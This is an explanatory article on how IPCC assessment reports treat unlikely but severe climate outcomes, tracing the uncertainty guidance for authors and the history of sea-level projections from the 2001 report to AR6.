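# How IPCC reports treat unlikely but severe climate outcomes, and what readers conclude about the risk

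## What the IPCC does and what "leaving out" can mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews what scientists know about climate change. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and 195 governments belong to it. Every five to eight years it recruits several hundred scientists to read the published literature and write an Assessment Report on what they think it supports. The IPCC does no research of its own. The first report came out in 1990 and the sixth (AR6) between 2021 and 2023, and authors are now drafting a seventh (AR7).

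Critics have long complained that IPCC reports leave out outcomes that are unlikely but would be very bad, such as the collapse of an ice sheet or the shutdown of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. They say this makes readers think the future is safer than it is. Other critics think the IPCC dwells too much on extreme futures. Whether the reports omit severe outcomes depends on what "leaving out" means, and the answer has changed from one Assessment Report to the next.

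### From published studies to the summary

The IPCC divides its subject among three Working Groups. Working Group I covers the physical climate, Working Group II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and Working Group III covers mitigation, meaning ways to cut emissions or take carbon dioxide out of the air. Each group writes its own volume, and a shorter Synthesis Report then combines their findings. In *Reports*, a chapter on how the IPCC produces its documents, Livingston counts 14 Special Reports on narrower topics and six reports on methods, such as how a country should tally its emissions. The volumes have grown along with the literature. Working Group I's ran to about 400 pages in 1990 and more than 1,500 in 2021, when it drew on over 14,000 publications by the IPCC's count.

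Governments first agree on an outline. Authors then draft the chapters, outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The report also has two summaries. The scientists alone write the Technical Summary, which is longer and more detailed. The Summary for Policymakers runs to about 30 pages, and government delegates approve it line by line at a plenary meeting, in discussion with the authors. Governments "accept" the chapters without going through the wording in the same way. Livingston notes that policymakers may refer mainly to the short summary. A finding that appears only deep in the chapters is therefore in the report, but few people outside the field will read it.

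### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors rate their findings on two scales that are easy to mix up. Confidence runs from very low to very high. IPCC's *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary to AR6's Working Group I volume, ties it to the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and to how far the different lines of evidence agree. No percentages go with it. Likelihood, on the other hand, is a probability put into words. Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers*, the 2021 summary of the same volume, set out the whole scale in a footnote:

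| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% or more |
| Extremely likely | 95% or more |
| Very likely | 90% or more |
| Likely | 66% or more |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | 33% or less |
| Very unlikely | 10% or less |
| Extremely unlikely | 5% or less |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% or less |

The likelihood categories overlap. An outcome with a 99% chance is also "likely", and "unlikely" covers every probability from zero to one in three. IPCC guidance specifies when to use the confidence and likelihood scales, and a single finding can have a rating on both.

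Climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level, illustrates the two scales. Nobody can measure it directly, and the estimates barely changed for decades. An IPCC table shows that the first three Assessment Reports gave 1.5–4.5°C, the fourth raised the lower end to 2.0°C, and the fifth returned it to 1.5°C. AR6 narrowed the estimate, giving a best estimate of 3°C, a *likely* range of 2.5–4.0°C and a *very likely* range of 2.0–5.0°C. The IPCC labels any value outside the *very likely* range a low-likelihood outcome.

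A very likely range leaves up to 10% of the probability outside it. If that 10% splits evenly between the two ends (an assumption, since the scale doesn't specify the split), the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C is up to one in twenty. By the same reasoning, the chance of a sensitivity above 4°C, the top of the likely range, is up to about one in six.

In the wording that governments approved, which the IPCC then carried back into the first chapter, the 2°C lower end of the range has high confidence, but the 5°C upper end, which matters most for risk, has only medium confidence. The generation of climate models available for AR6 ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, but the report based its range mainly on physical understanding and observations rather than on those models.

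### The vocabulary of unlikely outcomes

Statisticians call the far end of a probability distribution its tail. For climate sensitivity, the upper tail is roughly the range above 5°C, where each value is improbable and the consequences get worse as sensitivity rises.

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. The IPCC explains the idea in AR6's opening chapter with a ball resting in a valley. A hard enough shove, such as a run of severe droughts in the Amazon, can push the ball over the hill into the next valley, or steady warming can flatten the valley until the ball rolls away. In the same chapter, the IPCC reports that projections for the next century show no sign of the whole planet tipping into a permanently hot state, although regional systems such as the Amazon forest do tip in some models.

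Deep uncertainty means that experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities to use, or how to weigh the outcomes against each other. Climate scientists have a rough idea of the probabilities for climate sensitivity, but for the collapse of tall ice cliffs at the edge of Antarctica, they disagree about the mechanism itself, which the IPCC still calls hypothetical.

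AR6 uses the umbrella term "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome" for outcomes whose probability is low or not well known and whose impacts on society and ecosystems could be high. The draft chapter sent to governments included only events with a low probability. The final summary also included those whose probability is not well known, and the IPCC changed the chapter to match.

The wider definition is better, because a deeply uncertain process has no agreed probability that could count as low. But it makes the label misleading. Anyone who knows only the label will assume the chance is small, when in some cases nobody knows how large it is.

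### Emissions and response

A very bad climate future can come about in two ways, which arguments about the IPCC often fail to distinguish. People might emit far more than expected, or emissions might be moderate but the climate might respond to them more strongly than the best estimate.

AR6 treats emissions and the climate's response separately. For emissions, it uses five illustrative scenarios as inputs to climate models, from very low (SSP1-1.9) to very high (SSP5-8.5). SSP stands for Shared Socio-economic Pathway, and the last number is the approximate extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Allan and colleagues state that the IPCC is neutral on the assumptions behind these pathways. For the climate's response, AR6 gives a range of warming for each scenario. A "very likely" range for SSP5-8.5 therefore assumes that the world follows that scenario, and does not measure how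 likely that is.

The climate's response to emissions is uncertain enough that, for decades, a higher-emissions scenario could bring less warming than a lower one. In AR6's simulations for 2041–2060, the slowest-warming run under the very high emissions scenario warms less than the fastest-warming run under the very low one. By the end of the century, emissions affect warming more than this uncertainty does, but a medium emissions path could still bring high additional risk if climate sensitivity is near the top of its range.

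Allan and colleagues write that low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes could occur even if global temperature stays within its very likely range.

Critics who think the IPCC overstates the danger tend to question its high emissions scenarios, while those who think it understates the danger tend to question its account of how the climate responds to emissions, so both could be right.

### Four ways to leave an outcome out

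The IPCC may leave out an outcome because nobody has studied it. It assesses existing literature, so gaps in the literature carry over into its reports. Livingston describes how, before the 2015 Paris climate conference, IPCC speakers often told governments that there was too little evidence to compare the impacts of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. Governments then asked for a Special Report on that comparison. The IPCC called for new studies by a deadline, but the literature was still thin, which limited how the report could be framed. Gaps on severe outcomes are harder to fill this way because standard climate models do not fully represent tipping points or very slow processes. The spread of their results may therefore not cover everything the climate could do.

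An outcome can also appear in a chapter but not in the Summary for Policymakers. AR6's first chapter lists the break-up of the low cloud decks that reflect sunlight over parts of the ocean as a possible surprise, but the Summary for Policymakers does not mention it. The Technical Summary falls between the two in detail. It has a whole box on storylines of very high warming, which describe how such a future could unfold without giving a probability, while the Summary for Policymakers has one short paragraph on the subject.

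The IPCC describes some outcomes in words without giving a number. Allan and colleagues state with high confidence that strongly increased Antarctic melt and forest dieback "cannot be ruled out". Readers learn that the chance is not zero, but cannot tell whether it is one in ten or one in ten thousand. The 2023 Synthesis Report, in a sentence that Time quoted, adds that the probability of such outcomes rises with warming, but it gives no starting figure. Leaving out the number is sometimes right, because printing one that experts cannot defend would also mislead people.

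Finally, a report can give a number for an outcome but leave it out of the headline range, the one in its main tables. AR6's main figures for sea level in 2100 are likely ranges only, because the full distribution for ice-sheet processes could not be estimated. AR6 mentions a possible rise approaching 2 metres under very high emissions in a separate sentence, with low confidence, so a planner who copies only the main range will miss it.

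The charge that AR6 leaves out severe, improbable outcomes is plainly false if it means that the report does not mention them. A numbered finding in the Summary for Policymakers names ice-sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean circulation and warming well beyond the very likely range, and describes them as part of risk assessment. The charge is largely true if it means that such outcomes lack probabilities or are kept separate from the main figures. It is true of some outcomes if it means that they appear in the chapters but not in the Summary for Policymakers. It is also true where the literature does not cover an outcome, though the remedy then lies mostly with the people who fund and do research.

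A criticism of one IPCC report does not automatically apply to the next. In the preface to AR6's Working Group I volume, the IPCC listed low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes among its key new topics, so a complaint that was fair in 2007 may have been out of date by 2021. IPCC's *AR7 WGI Chapter outlines* (2026) assigns Chapter 8 to abrupt changes, low-likelihood high-impact events and critical thresholds, including tipping points. According to the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international climate research, no earlier Working Group I report has had a dedicated chapter of this kind. The WCRP and IPCC held a preparatory workshop in Paris in November 2025 and published its report, *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), the following July. The authors and government delegates have yet to settle how much of Chapter 8 will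 reach the Summary for Policymakers.

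## What the guidance tells authors to do with unlikely outcomes

Since 2000 the IPCC has given its authors written guidance on how to rate uncertain findings. Any policy of leaving out severe, unlikely outcomes would probably appear there.

### Three notes in ten years

Only Working Group I used formal uncertainty language in the first Assessment Report, and Working Group II added verbal confidence ratings in the second (O'Reilly 2022, *Uncertainty*). In 2000, ahead of the third report, Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first guidance meant for all three groups. One of the questions they began with, quoted by Moss in *Reducing Doubt About Uncertainty* (2011), was how to keep slight disagreements among scientists from looking like pure speculation.

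Moss and Schneider tied each level of confidence to a range of probabilities. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) report in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* that very low confidence meant 0–5% and medium confidence 33–67%. Moss and Schneider also asked authors to judge certainty by the amount of evidence and how far experts agreed. Working Groups I and II applied the guidance in their own ways, chapter by chapter, but Working Group III did not.

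For the fourth report, IPCC (2005) cut the guidance to four pages and defined confidence as the odds of being right. High confidence meant about 8 chances in 10, low confidence about 2 in 10, and very low confidence less than 1 in 10. Authors who could not trust a range had to use a vaguer statement. The IPCC asked authors to pay attention to outcomes "of potential high consequence", but only where probabilistic methods were available.

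In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It recommended that authors give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence behind them, and that they stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined ones. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) rewrote the rules that year. It kept the five confidence levels but no longer defined them with numbers. The chairs of the Working Groups compared the old and new versions in the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017).

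That change made unlikely outcomes harder to describe. In 2007, "very low confidence" that an ice sheet would collapse also meant that the chance was under one in ten. Since 2010 the phrase has had no number attached. The Council had a good reason for its advice, because a number based on thin evidence looks more certain than it is, but the change removed the numbers from descriptions of outcomes with thin evidence.

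The IPCC kept the 2010 note for AR6, and AR7 authors appear to be using it too. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for two IPCC workshops in February 2026, cites the note as the basis for confidence ratings. Skea chairs the IPCC, but the IPCC has not formally endorsed the briefing. The December 2024 meeting that planned AR7 had nine cross-cutting topics chosen in advance, and participants added three more, including tipping points, but none of the twelve was uncertainty language (IPCC, 2025). The IPCC scheduled the expert review of Working Group I's first draft for August to October 2026 (IPCC, 2026), so any new guidance would now reach that group's authors after they had written a full draft.

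### The 2010 note step by step

In paragraph 8 of the note, Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, authors state a confidence level or a probability. If only one rating is at the top of its scale, they do the same when they can, and otherwise give both ratings, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they give only the two ratings, known in the note as summary terms. The note has no instruction for the three remaining combinations, such as medium evidence with medium agreement.

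Paragraph 9 gives authors no fixed formula for turning evidence and agreement into a confidence level, so two teams could rate the same literature differently. Authors should present findings with low or very low confidence only in "areas of major concern", and they should explain why they are presenting them. This exception allows a team to report a low-confidence finding about a severe outcome such as ice-sheet collapse, which is plainly a major concern.

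The guidance covers probabilities last. Authors can base a likelihood on statistics, model runs or a formal survey of experts, but they may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Paragraph 11 then lists six criteria, A to F, ordered by how much scientists can know about a variable, from least to most.

| Criterion | What authors know | What they should give |
|---|---|---|
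| A | The variable is ambiguous, or its causes are poorly known | Evidence and agreement terms, without a confidence level |
| B | The direction of change but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement terms |
| C | The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement terms |
| D | A range | A likelihood or probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence alone; the chance of values outside the range "if appropriate" |
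| E | The probability of an event or of a set of outcomes | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high; authors should consider rating other outcomes too, including the tails |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high; numbers for the tails as far as possible |

The guidance is not entirely consistent about the condition on confidence, which applies to criteria E and F but not to D. Paragraph 9 also lets authors omit the confidence level next to a probability when confidence is high, which suggests that they may give a probability with medium confidence if they state that level. However, the Working Group chairs state flatly in the annex that authors should assign a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high.

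### A collapse and a temperature range

Suppose a chapter team has to assess whether part of an ice sheet will collapse before 2100. It has a handful of modelling studies. One group of modellers finds a fast collapse, the others find none, and nobody has observed such a collapse. The team rates the evidence as limited and agreement as low, and under paragraph 8 it reports only those two ratings. Criterion A also applies because the causes are poorly known, so the team should not give a confidence level. It explains what would drive a collapse and what signs to watch for. Readers learn of a possible disaster labelled "limited evidence, low agreement", which a planner cannot compare with any other risk.

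The collapse ends up without a probability when the team classifies the evidence under paragraph 8. That classification doesn't depend on how much damage a collapse would do, so a harmless process that was equally poorly understood would get the same label.

AR5 gave probabilities for both tails of climate sensitivity, which scientists have studied for decades. Its authors judged that sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence), extremely unlikely to be below 1°C (high confidence) and very unlikely to be above 6°C (medium confidence). *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) quotes the passage as an example of authors reporting the tails. The passage also shows that AR5's authors did not treat high confidence as a strict condition for giving a probability, since they had only medium confidence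 in the upper tail.

Even for a well-studied variable, a report can leave out unlikely outcomes. Under criterion D, authors give a range and add the chance of values outside it only if they think it appropriate. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues note that AR5's authors chose the "likely" range more often than any other. Unless authors add a further statement, readers don't know how much of the remaining probability lies on the dangerous side of the range.

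Under the six criteria, authors should give the most detail about unlikely outcomes for the variables they understand best. But many of the outcomes that worry the IPCC's critics are poorly understood.

### What the note offers unlikely outcomes

Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage every author team to report on the tails of key variables, with numbers when possible and in words when appropriate. They reason on the first page of their guidance note that risk depends on both probability and consequence, so information on the tails "can be especially important". In their view, improbable outcomes matter most when the effects are large, long-lasting, widespread or irreversible. They never say that a team may leave out a severe outcome because it is unlikely.

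Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest rating causes and effects separately. A team could have low confidence that an ice sheet will collapse but high confidence in how far the sea would rise if it did. Readers would then at least learn how large the danger is. They recommend this particularly for conditional outcomes with severe consequences, as long as the report's authors are sure of the effect.

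Several of the note's warnings are about errors that would make extreme outcomes seem less likely than they are. Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, as former IPCC participants have described. New estimates stay too close to old ones, which psychologists call anchoring. Experts also tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, the possibility that their model of a system is wrong or incomplete. The IPCC had already warned authors about all three in 2005. In 2010 Mastrandrea and colleagues added the advice that each author should write down a personal estimate before the group discusses it, since otherwise the agreed range may be too narrow.

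In one sentence of the note, Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to be aware of the trade-off between false positives (claims that turn out to be untrue) and false negatives (real effects that authors miss) when they word findings. They don't say which error is worse, although for a catastrophic outcome one can do far more harm than the other.

Omission is therefore a side effect of the rules, and an easy one to produce because some instructions are firmer than others. Authors "are encouraged" to report tails, should "consider" rating them, and should do so "when possible" or "if appropriate". Under criterion A, by contrast, confidence "should not be assigned". A team that follows only the firm instructions will end up without a number for collapse and will not have broken any rule.

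According to O'Reilly, outcomes can also be left out because the IPCC expects authors to rate each "key finding", and knowledge that they cannot rate tends not to count as key. Her examples include the rapid break-up of polar ice sheets, Indigenous knowledge, and social research on what helps or hinders political change.

There is a strong case for withholding a precise probability that nobody can defend, but a weaker case for withholding a rough one. The Council recommended formal expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for their probabilities, and Mastrandrea and colleagues accept it as a basis for a likelihood. But they also say that confidence should be high before authors state the likelihood of an event. A survey of experts who disagree about the mechanism will rarely produce high confidence, so elicitation is least useful for the poorly understood outcomes where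 authors most need it.

Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, reviews several proposed ways around this. The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn object that if a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, as one common view holds, it is unclear why authors can't express their confidence as a number. Casey Helgeson and colleagues would keep both scales but attach confidence to the width of the probability range, an option the 2010 note doesn't include. A team might then have high confidence that the chance of a collapse is below one in three, and low confidence that it is below one in twenty. This would suit severe outcomes well, because authors could give readers a rough upper limit without overstating what they know.

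### Which findings reach the summary

Authors do not always apply the note as its writers intended. Janzwood counted uncertainty terms in three IPCC Special Reports, on 1.5°C of warming (2018), on land (2019) and on the ocean and frozen regions (2019). He also interviewed fourteen people who had worked on the two later reports. Most were chapter authors, and the rest were members of the IPCC Bureau, its elected scientific leadership, who trained and supported the authors.

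The IPCC's Summaries for Policymakers now use more uncertainty terms. AR4's averaged 4.3 per page, while those of both 2019 reports averaged about 11. Most of the terms are now confidence ratings, which made up 79% of the total in the summary of the 1.5°C report, 94% in the land report and 98.5% in the ocean report. Likelihood terms made up only 6% in the 1.5°C summary. Readers of the summaries therefore mostly learn how good the evidence is and seldom how probable an outcome is.

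Janzwood also compared the summaries with the chapters they summarize. Evidence and agreement terms, the only rating available for a poorly understood collapse, are common in the chapters but make up only 1.5% of the terms in the land summary, 0.5% in the ocean summary and none in the 1.5°C summary. Low-certainty ratings also appear fairly often in the chapters but are almost absent from the summaries.

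Janzwood's interviews help explain why. Nobody had expressly told authors to keep low-confidence findings out, but everyone interviewed thought the summary should mainly present the most robust knowledge. One author described asking of any low-confidence finding, "why are we having it in the SPM?", because space was short. Another expected governments to say at the approval meeting, "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know." A low-certainty finding could still get in if policymakers had a particular interest in it, but its authors had to defend it vigorously.

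The 2010 guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues reserves low-confidence findings for areas of major concern, which ought to favour including a possible catastrophe. The authors Janzwood interviewed had in effect made this instruction stricter. They described a general preference for certainty, with exceptions possible if someone was prepared to argue hard for them.

IPCC authors also disagreed about when to give a probability. One chapter team in the ocean report avoided likelihood terms whenever it lacked high confidence in the models. It therefore gave its glacier projections only a medium confidence rating, although it had consistent numerical data, and one member admitted that the team had not done this every time. Other authors thought that a likelihood already implied high confidence, or wanted to print both ratings side by side. Several blamed a lack of time, and some said that teams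 added the ratings only at the end of the writing. As a result, the same projection could have a probability in one chapter but not in another.

Janzwood's counts and interviews are limited evidence about severe outcomes. The counts sort findings by certainty, not by how bad the outcome would be, so some of the missing low-certainty findings may have been trivial. Only two of the fourteen people interviewed had worked on a Working Group I report, the volume that covers ice sheets and ocean currents. In 2021, Working Group I included a numbered finding on low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes in its summary, which shows that authors can overcome the preference for certainty.

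### Cautious words and severe outcomes

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted 3,191 ratings in AR5's Working Group I volume, 1,979 for confidence and 1,212 for likelihood. They ranked the confidence levels from 1 to 5 and the likelihood terms from 1 to 6 by certainty, giving opposite terms such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" the same rank. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were low to medium, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The average rank was 3.3 for confidence and 3.5 for likelihood, and the averages were similar in the rest of the volume. The most extreme terms on either scale never made up more than 8%.

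These averages complicate Janzwood's account. If authors had strongly filtered out uncertain findings in 2013, the summary's ratings should have been clearly more certain than the chapters' ratings, but they were not. Authors may have filtered findings this way mainly in other Working Groups, or more strongly in the later Special Reports.

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call the tone of IPCC reports "remarkably conservative" and contrast it with the overwhelming agreement among scientists that humans are changing the climate. They suggest that the tone comes from the guidance itself, the complexity of the climate, and pressure from people who dispute climate science, which makes authors careful to avoid mistakes. They suspect that this pressure matters most. Counting words cannot show that, because careful authors who felt no pressure might choose the same terms.

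Corey Bradshaw, one of the researchers, went further in a University of Adelaide press release, *Study shows IPCC is underselling climate change* (2019). He said that the real certainty was higher than the IPCC implied and that the threats were "much worse". The second claim does not follow from the word count, because confidence concerns only the evidence. Authors can have medium confidence that an effect is small, and the true effect could be larger or smaller than they estimate. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues do cite other researchers who think that AR5 set its warming and sea-level figures too low, but those arguments rest on physical projections and do not depend on the word count.

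The count also depends on how authors divide up their findings. AR5 stated as fact, without a rating, that the total extra heating of the planet is positive. It then rated ten separate influences on that heating, six of them with low or medium confidence. These less certain parts lower the average, which leaves out the best-established finding. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues recognise the problem and want the IPCC to give established facts a top rating of their own.

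A report can score lower on average certainty because it covers severe outcomes more fully, and a chapter team could raise its score by deleting every low-confidence sentence about ice-sheet collapse. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues rightly list the encouragement to report unlikely extremes among the reasons for so many weak ratings. The statement that climate sensitivity is very unlikely to exceed 6°C, for example, has only medium confidence, so it lowers the report's average certainty even though it gives readers important information about the risk.

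## Case history: sea-level rise from the 2001 report to the 2021 report

Sea level rises mainly because seawater expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the ocean. Scientists can model how seawater expands and how mountain glaciers shrink fairly well, but they have much more trouble modelling the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, which together hold enough ice to raise the sea by about 65 metres. Most of the argument over the IPCC's sea-level figures is about how fast that ice could reach the ocean.

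### From 88 cm to 59 cm

In 2001, IPCC Working Group I projected that sea level would rise by 9 to 88 cm between 1990 and 2100, across 35 emissions scenarios. That range excluded instability of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which rests on rock below sea level and could by itself raise the sea by 6 metres. The chapter reported wide agreement that a major loss of this ice was very unlikely before 2100, so its readers had a rough probability for the worst case that the range left out.

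That judgment lasted only until the next report. In early 2002 a large section of Larsen B, a floating ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up in about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. The Jakobshavn glacier in Greenland had also sped up after losing its floating tongue. Losing a shelf barely raises sea level, because the ice is already afloat, but a shelf also presses against the rock around it and holds back the glaciers that feed it, an effect called buttressing. In AR4's chapter on projections, the IPCC (2007) acknowledged that ice-sheet models lacked some of the processes behind the rapid thinning.

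One of the hardest processes to model was the retreat of the grounding line, the place where a glacier lifts off its bed and starts to float. If the ice thins there, the line moves inland. The glacier then has less friction with its bed, so it flows faster and thins further. Researchers had measured retreats of up to about 1 km a year in West Antarctica.

AR4 did include one rough calculation. It assumed that all the fast-flowing Antarctic ice streams that reach the sea directly or through a small shelf thinned by 2 metres a year, roughly the faster rates observed in one part of West Antarctica. The sea would then rise by about 1.5 mm a year, or 15 cm in a century. AR4 gave this as an indicative upper limit for the 21st century.

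AR4's Summary for Policymakers projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm between 1980–1999 and the 2090s. The figures appeared under the heading "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Below the table, the IPCC explained that it had left out the full effects of changing ice flow because there was no basis for them in the published literature. It estimated that the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 cm if the extra flow grew in step with temperature. It added that larger values "cannot be excluded", but that it understood too little to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound. The summary did not include the chapter's indicative limit.

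The table did include some ice flow, though. In *The IPCC sea level numbers*, the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2007) broke down the highest scenario. Its best estimates were 28 cm from expanding seawater, 12 cm from glaciers and minus 3 cm from snowfall and melting on the ice sheets, because in the models Antarctica gained more ice than Greenland lost. For faster ice flow, the IPCC authors assumed that the 1993–2003 rate would stay constant, which added 3 cm. The two ice sheets therefore made no net contribution to the total of 40 cm. At the approval meeting, the German delegation, which included Rahmstorf, proposed removing the flow term from the table and discussing it only in the text. The proposal found no support, partly because the authors could not recalculate the ranges quickly.

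Many readers concluded that the IPCC had cut its worst case from 88 to 59 cm, and some journalists reported this. Rahmstorf showed why the two numbers are not comparable. The 88 cm included 18 cm for uncertainty about land ice, and without it the 2001 figure was 70 cm. AR4's projections ended about five years earlier, which lowered the figure to 65 cm. The 2001 range covered 95% of the probability and AR4's only 90%, which lowered it by another 3 cm. On a like-for-like basis, the upper figure fell from about 62 cm to 59 cm. The IPCC made the same point in a footnote but did not include the calculation.

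Rahmstorf also found that the sea-level ranges reflected less warming than the temperature ranges printed beside them. The temperature ranges went up to 6.4°C because they allowed for land and oceans absorbing less carbon dioxide as they warm. The sea-level ranges did not allow for this and reflected at most 5.2°C of warming. He estimated that including this effect would add about 15 cm to the upper end of the sea-level range. Because ice flow would add more and the models had underestimated past sea-level rise, he thought a rise of more than a metre could not be ruled out.

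### The argument in *Science*

In September 2007 the Princeton climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three co-authors published the complaint in *Science*. *The limits of consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC had already settled whether climate change was real, and that governments now needed to hear about the extremes that a consensus "may exclude or downplay". According to extracts published by Grist, the paper objected that AR4's main numbers showed a smaller uncertainty and a lower upper bound than those of 2001, just as observations were showing that the ice-sheet models were inadequate. It also noted that the 2001 summary gave a number for West Antarctica's possible contribution after this century, while AR4's Working Group I summary did not mention that ice sheet.

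AR4 did cover this risk in Working Group II's volume, where the IPCC expressed medium confidence that 1–4°C of further warming would destroy at least part of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly of the West Antarctic one, over centuries to millennia. This would raise sea level by 4 to 6 metres or more.

Oppenheimer and his co-authors thought the AR4 team could instead have extrapolated from observations for this century and surveyed experts for the longer term. They also pointed to a precedent. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss with models that left out a group of chemical reactions most researchers had discounted, and assessment authors played down this flaw in the models' structure. In 1985 other scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, and the discounted reactions turned out to be the cause.

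Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired Working Group I, replied with several colleagues in January 2008. In the opening of their letter, reproduced in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), they accused the critics of "several misleading statements". Their main defence was that the summary did state the qualification. In *Response*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) answered that readers notice a number in a prominent table but often ignore qualifications in the text. They wrote that people were frequently quoting the 59 cm figure with no qualification.

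Solomon and her colleagues were right that the summary stated the exclusion in the table's heading and explained it in a full bullet point. The misreadings that Rahmstorf collected within weeks of the summary's release support the claim Oppenheimer and his co-authors made about readers, although nobody in the exchange gave a count. Their comparison of the 2001 and 2007 upper bounds was weaker, because most of the difference came from the change in method.

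Despite the tone of the debate, both sides accepted that the models lacked the important ice processes. They disagreed mainly over whether a caveat in words is enough when the number beside it is precise.

### AR5: a likely range and one more sentence

By 2013, modellers had made enough progress for AR5 to include changes in ice flow in its projections. In *Sea Level Change*, Church, Clark and colleagues (2013) projected a rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 under RCP8.5, the highest scenario. They attributed the higher projections than AR4's mainly to better modelling of land ice.

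AR5 also called its models' 5–95% range only "likely", with medium confidence, to allow for what the models might be missing. Such a range would normally count as "very likely". The change leaves up to a third of the probability outside the range. In slides hosted by UCAR, an AR5 author wrote that likely ranges are "NOT upper bounds".

Church and colleagues found too little evidence to give a probability for any level above the range. They wrote that only a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest below sea level could push the rise substantially higher this century, and they had medium confidence that this would add no more than "several tenths of a meter". They improved on the caveat in AR4 by naming the danger and roughly limiting its size, but they still gave no probability for it.

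Some higher projections from semi-empirical models were also outside the range. These models extend the past statistical relationship between sea level and temperature or heating, without simulating the physics of ice, and some gave figures about twice as high. Church and colleagues had low confidence in them because scientists disagreed about whether they were reliable, even though they fitted the 20th-century record.

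Within three years, the glaciologists Robert DeConto and David Pollard challenged the limit of several tenths of a metre. In their 2016 model, Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100 and more than 15 metres by 2500 if emissions continued unabated. The IPCC (2016) listed the result on a poster that May among recent scientific advances, alongside AR5's finding on Antarctic collapse.

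In its 2019 Special Report on the ocean and frozen regions, the IPCC raised the likely range for sea-level rise. The following year, several past and present IPCC authors argued in the journal *One Earth* that a rise above the IPCC's range was far more probable than one below it. They thought the IPCC's terminology could unintentionally mask the worst cases, according to *Sea-level Rise by 2100 Could Exceed IPCC Projections Under High Emissions Scenarios*, a summary by the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, which campaigns on the loss of snow and ice.

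### AR6: two sets of projections

For AR6, Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues, who wrote the chapter on oceans, ice and sea level, gave two sets of projections. The first, which gives the likely range, covers only processes that scientists can project with at least medium confidence. The second adds poorly understood ice-sheet processes and carries low confidence. Allan and colleagues relied on this second set in the Summary for Policymakers when they wrote that they could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or nearly 5 metres by 2150, under very high emissions.

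The table gives the main figures in metres. Apart from the first row, they are for the highest emissions scenario in each report.

| Report | Period | Range | What the range covers | What the authors added about higher values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1990 to 2100 | 0.09–0.88 (all scenarios) | Models plus some uncertainty about land ice | Major West Antarctic loss very unlikely this century |
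| AR4 (2007) | 1980–1999 to 2090–2099 | 0.26–0.59 (0.18–0.59 across all scenarios) | Models, with extra ice flow fixed at the 1993–2003 rate | 0.1–0.2 more if flow grows with temperature; larger values not excluded |
| AR5 (2013) | 1986–2005 to 2100 | 0.52–0.98 | Likely range | Antarctic collapse could add up to several tenths of a metre |
| Ocean report (2019) | 1995–2014 to 2100 | 0.58–1.07 | Likely range | Planners who can tolerate little risk may want to look higher |
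| AR6 (2021) | 1995–2014 to 2100 | 0.63–1.01 | Likely range, from processes with at least medium confidence | Approaching 2 by 2100 and 5 by 2150, with low confidence |

The 2019 figures are Fox-Kemper and colleagues' conversions to AR6's baseline, on which AR5's range becomes 0.49–0.95 metres. The top of the likely range therefore changed little in eight years, rising from 0.95 to 1.07 metres and then falling to 1.01. The figure for outcomes above the range moved much more, from several tenths of a metre above the top of the range to nearly a full metre above it. A reader who follows only the likely range would conclude that the risk from Antarctica had stayed about the same.

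The chapter gives more numbers than the summary. With the low-confidence processes included, its central range for 2100 is 0.6–1.6 metres, and its 5th–95th percentile range is 0.5–2.3 metres. The summary's "approaching 2 m" falls between the upper ends of these ranges. Fox-Kemper and colleagues built the ranges as a "probability box", which takes the outer limits of several sets of projections because experts cannot agree on which set to trust. The upper end of the central range therefore does not mean a one-in-six chance of exceeding 1.6 metres, and they chose not to call the range "likely".

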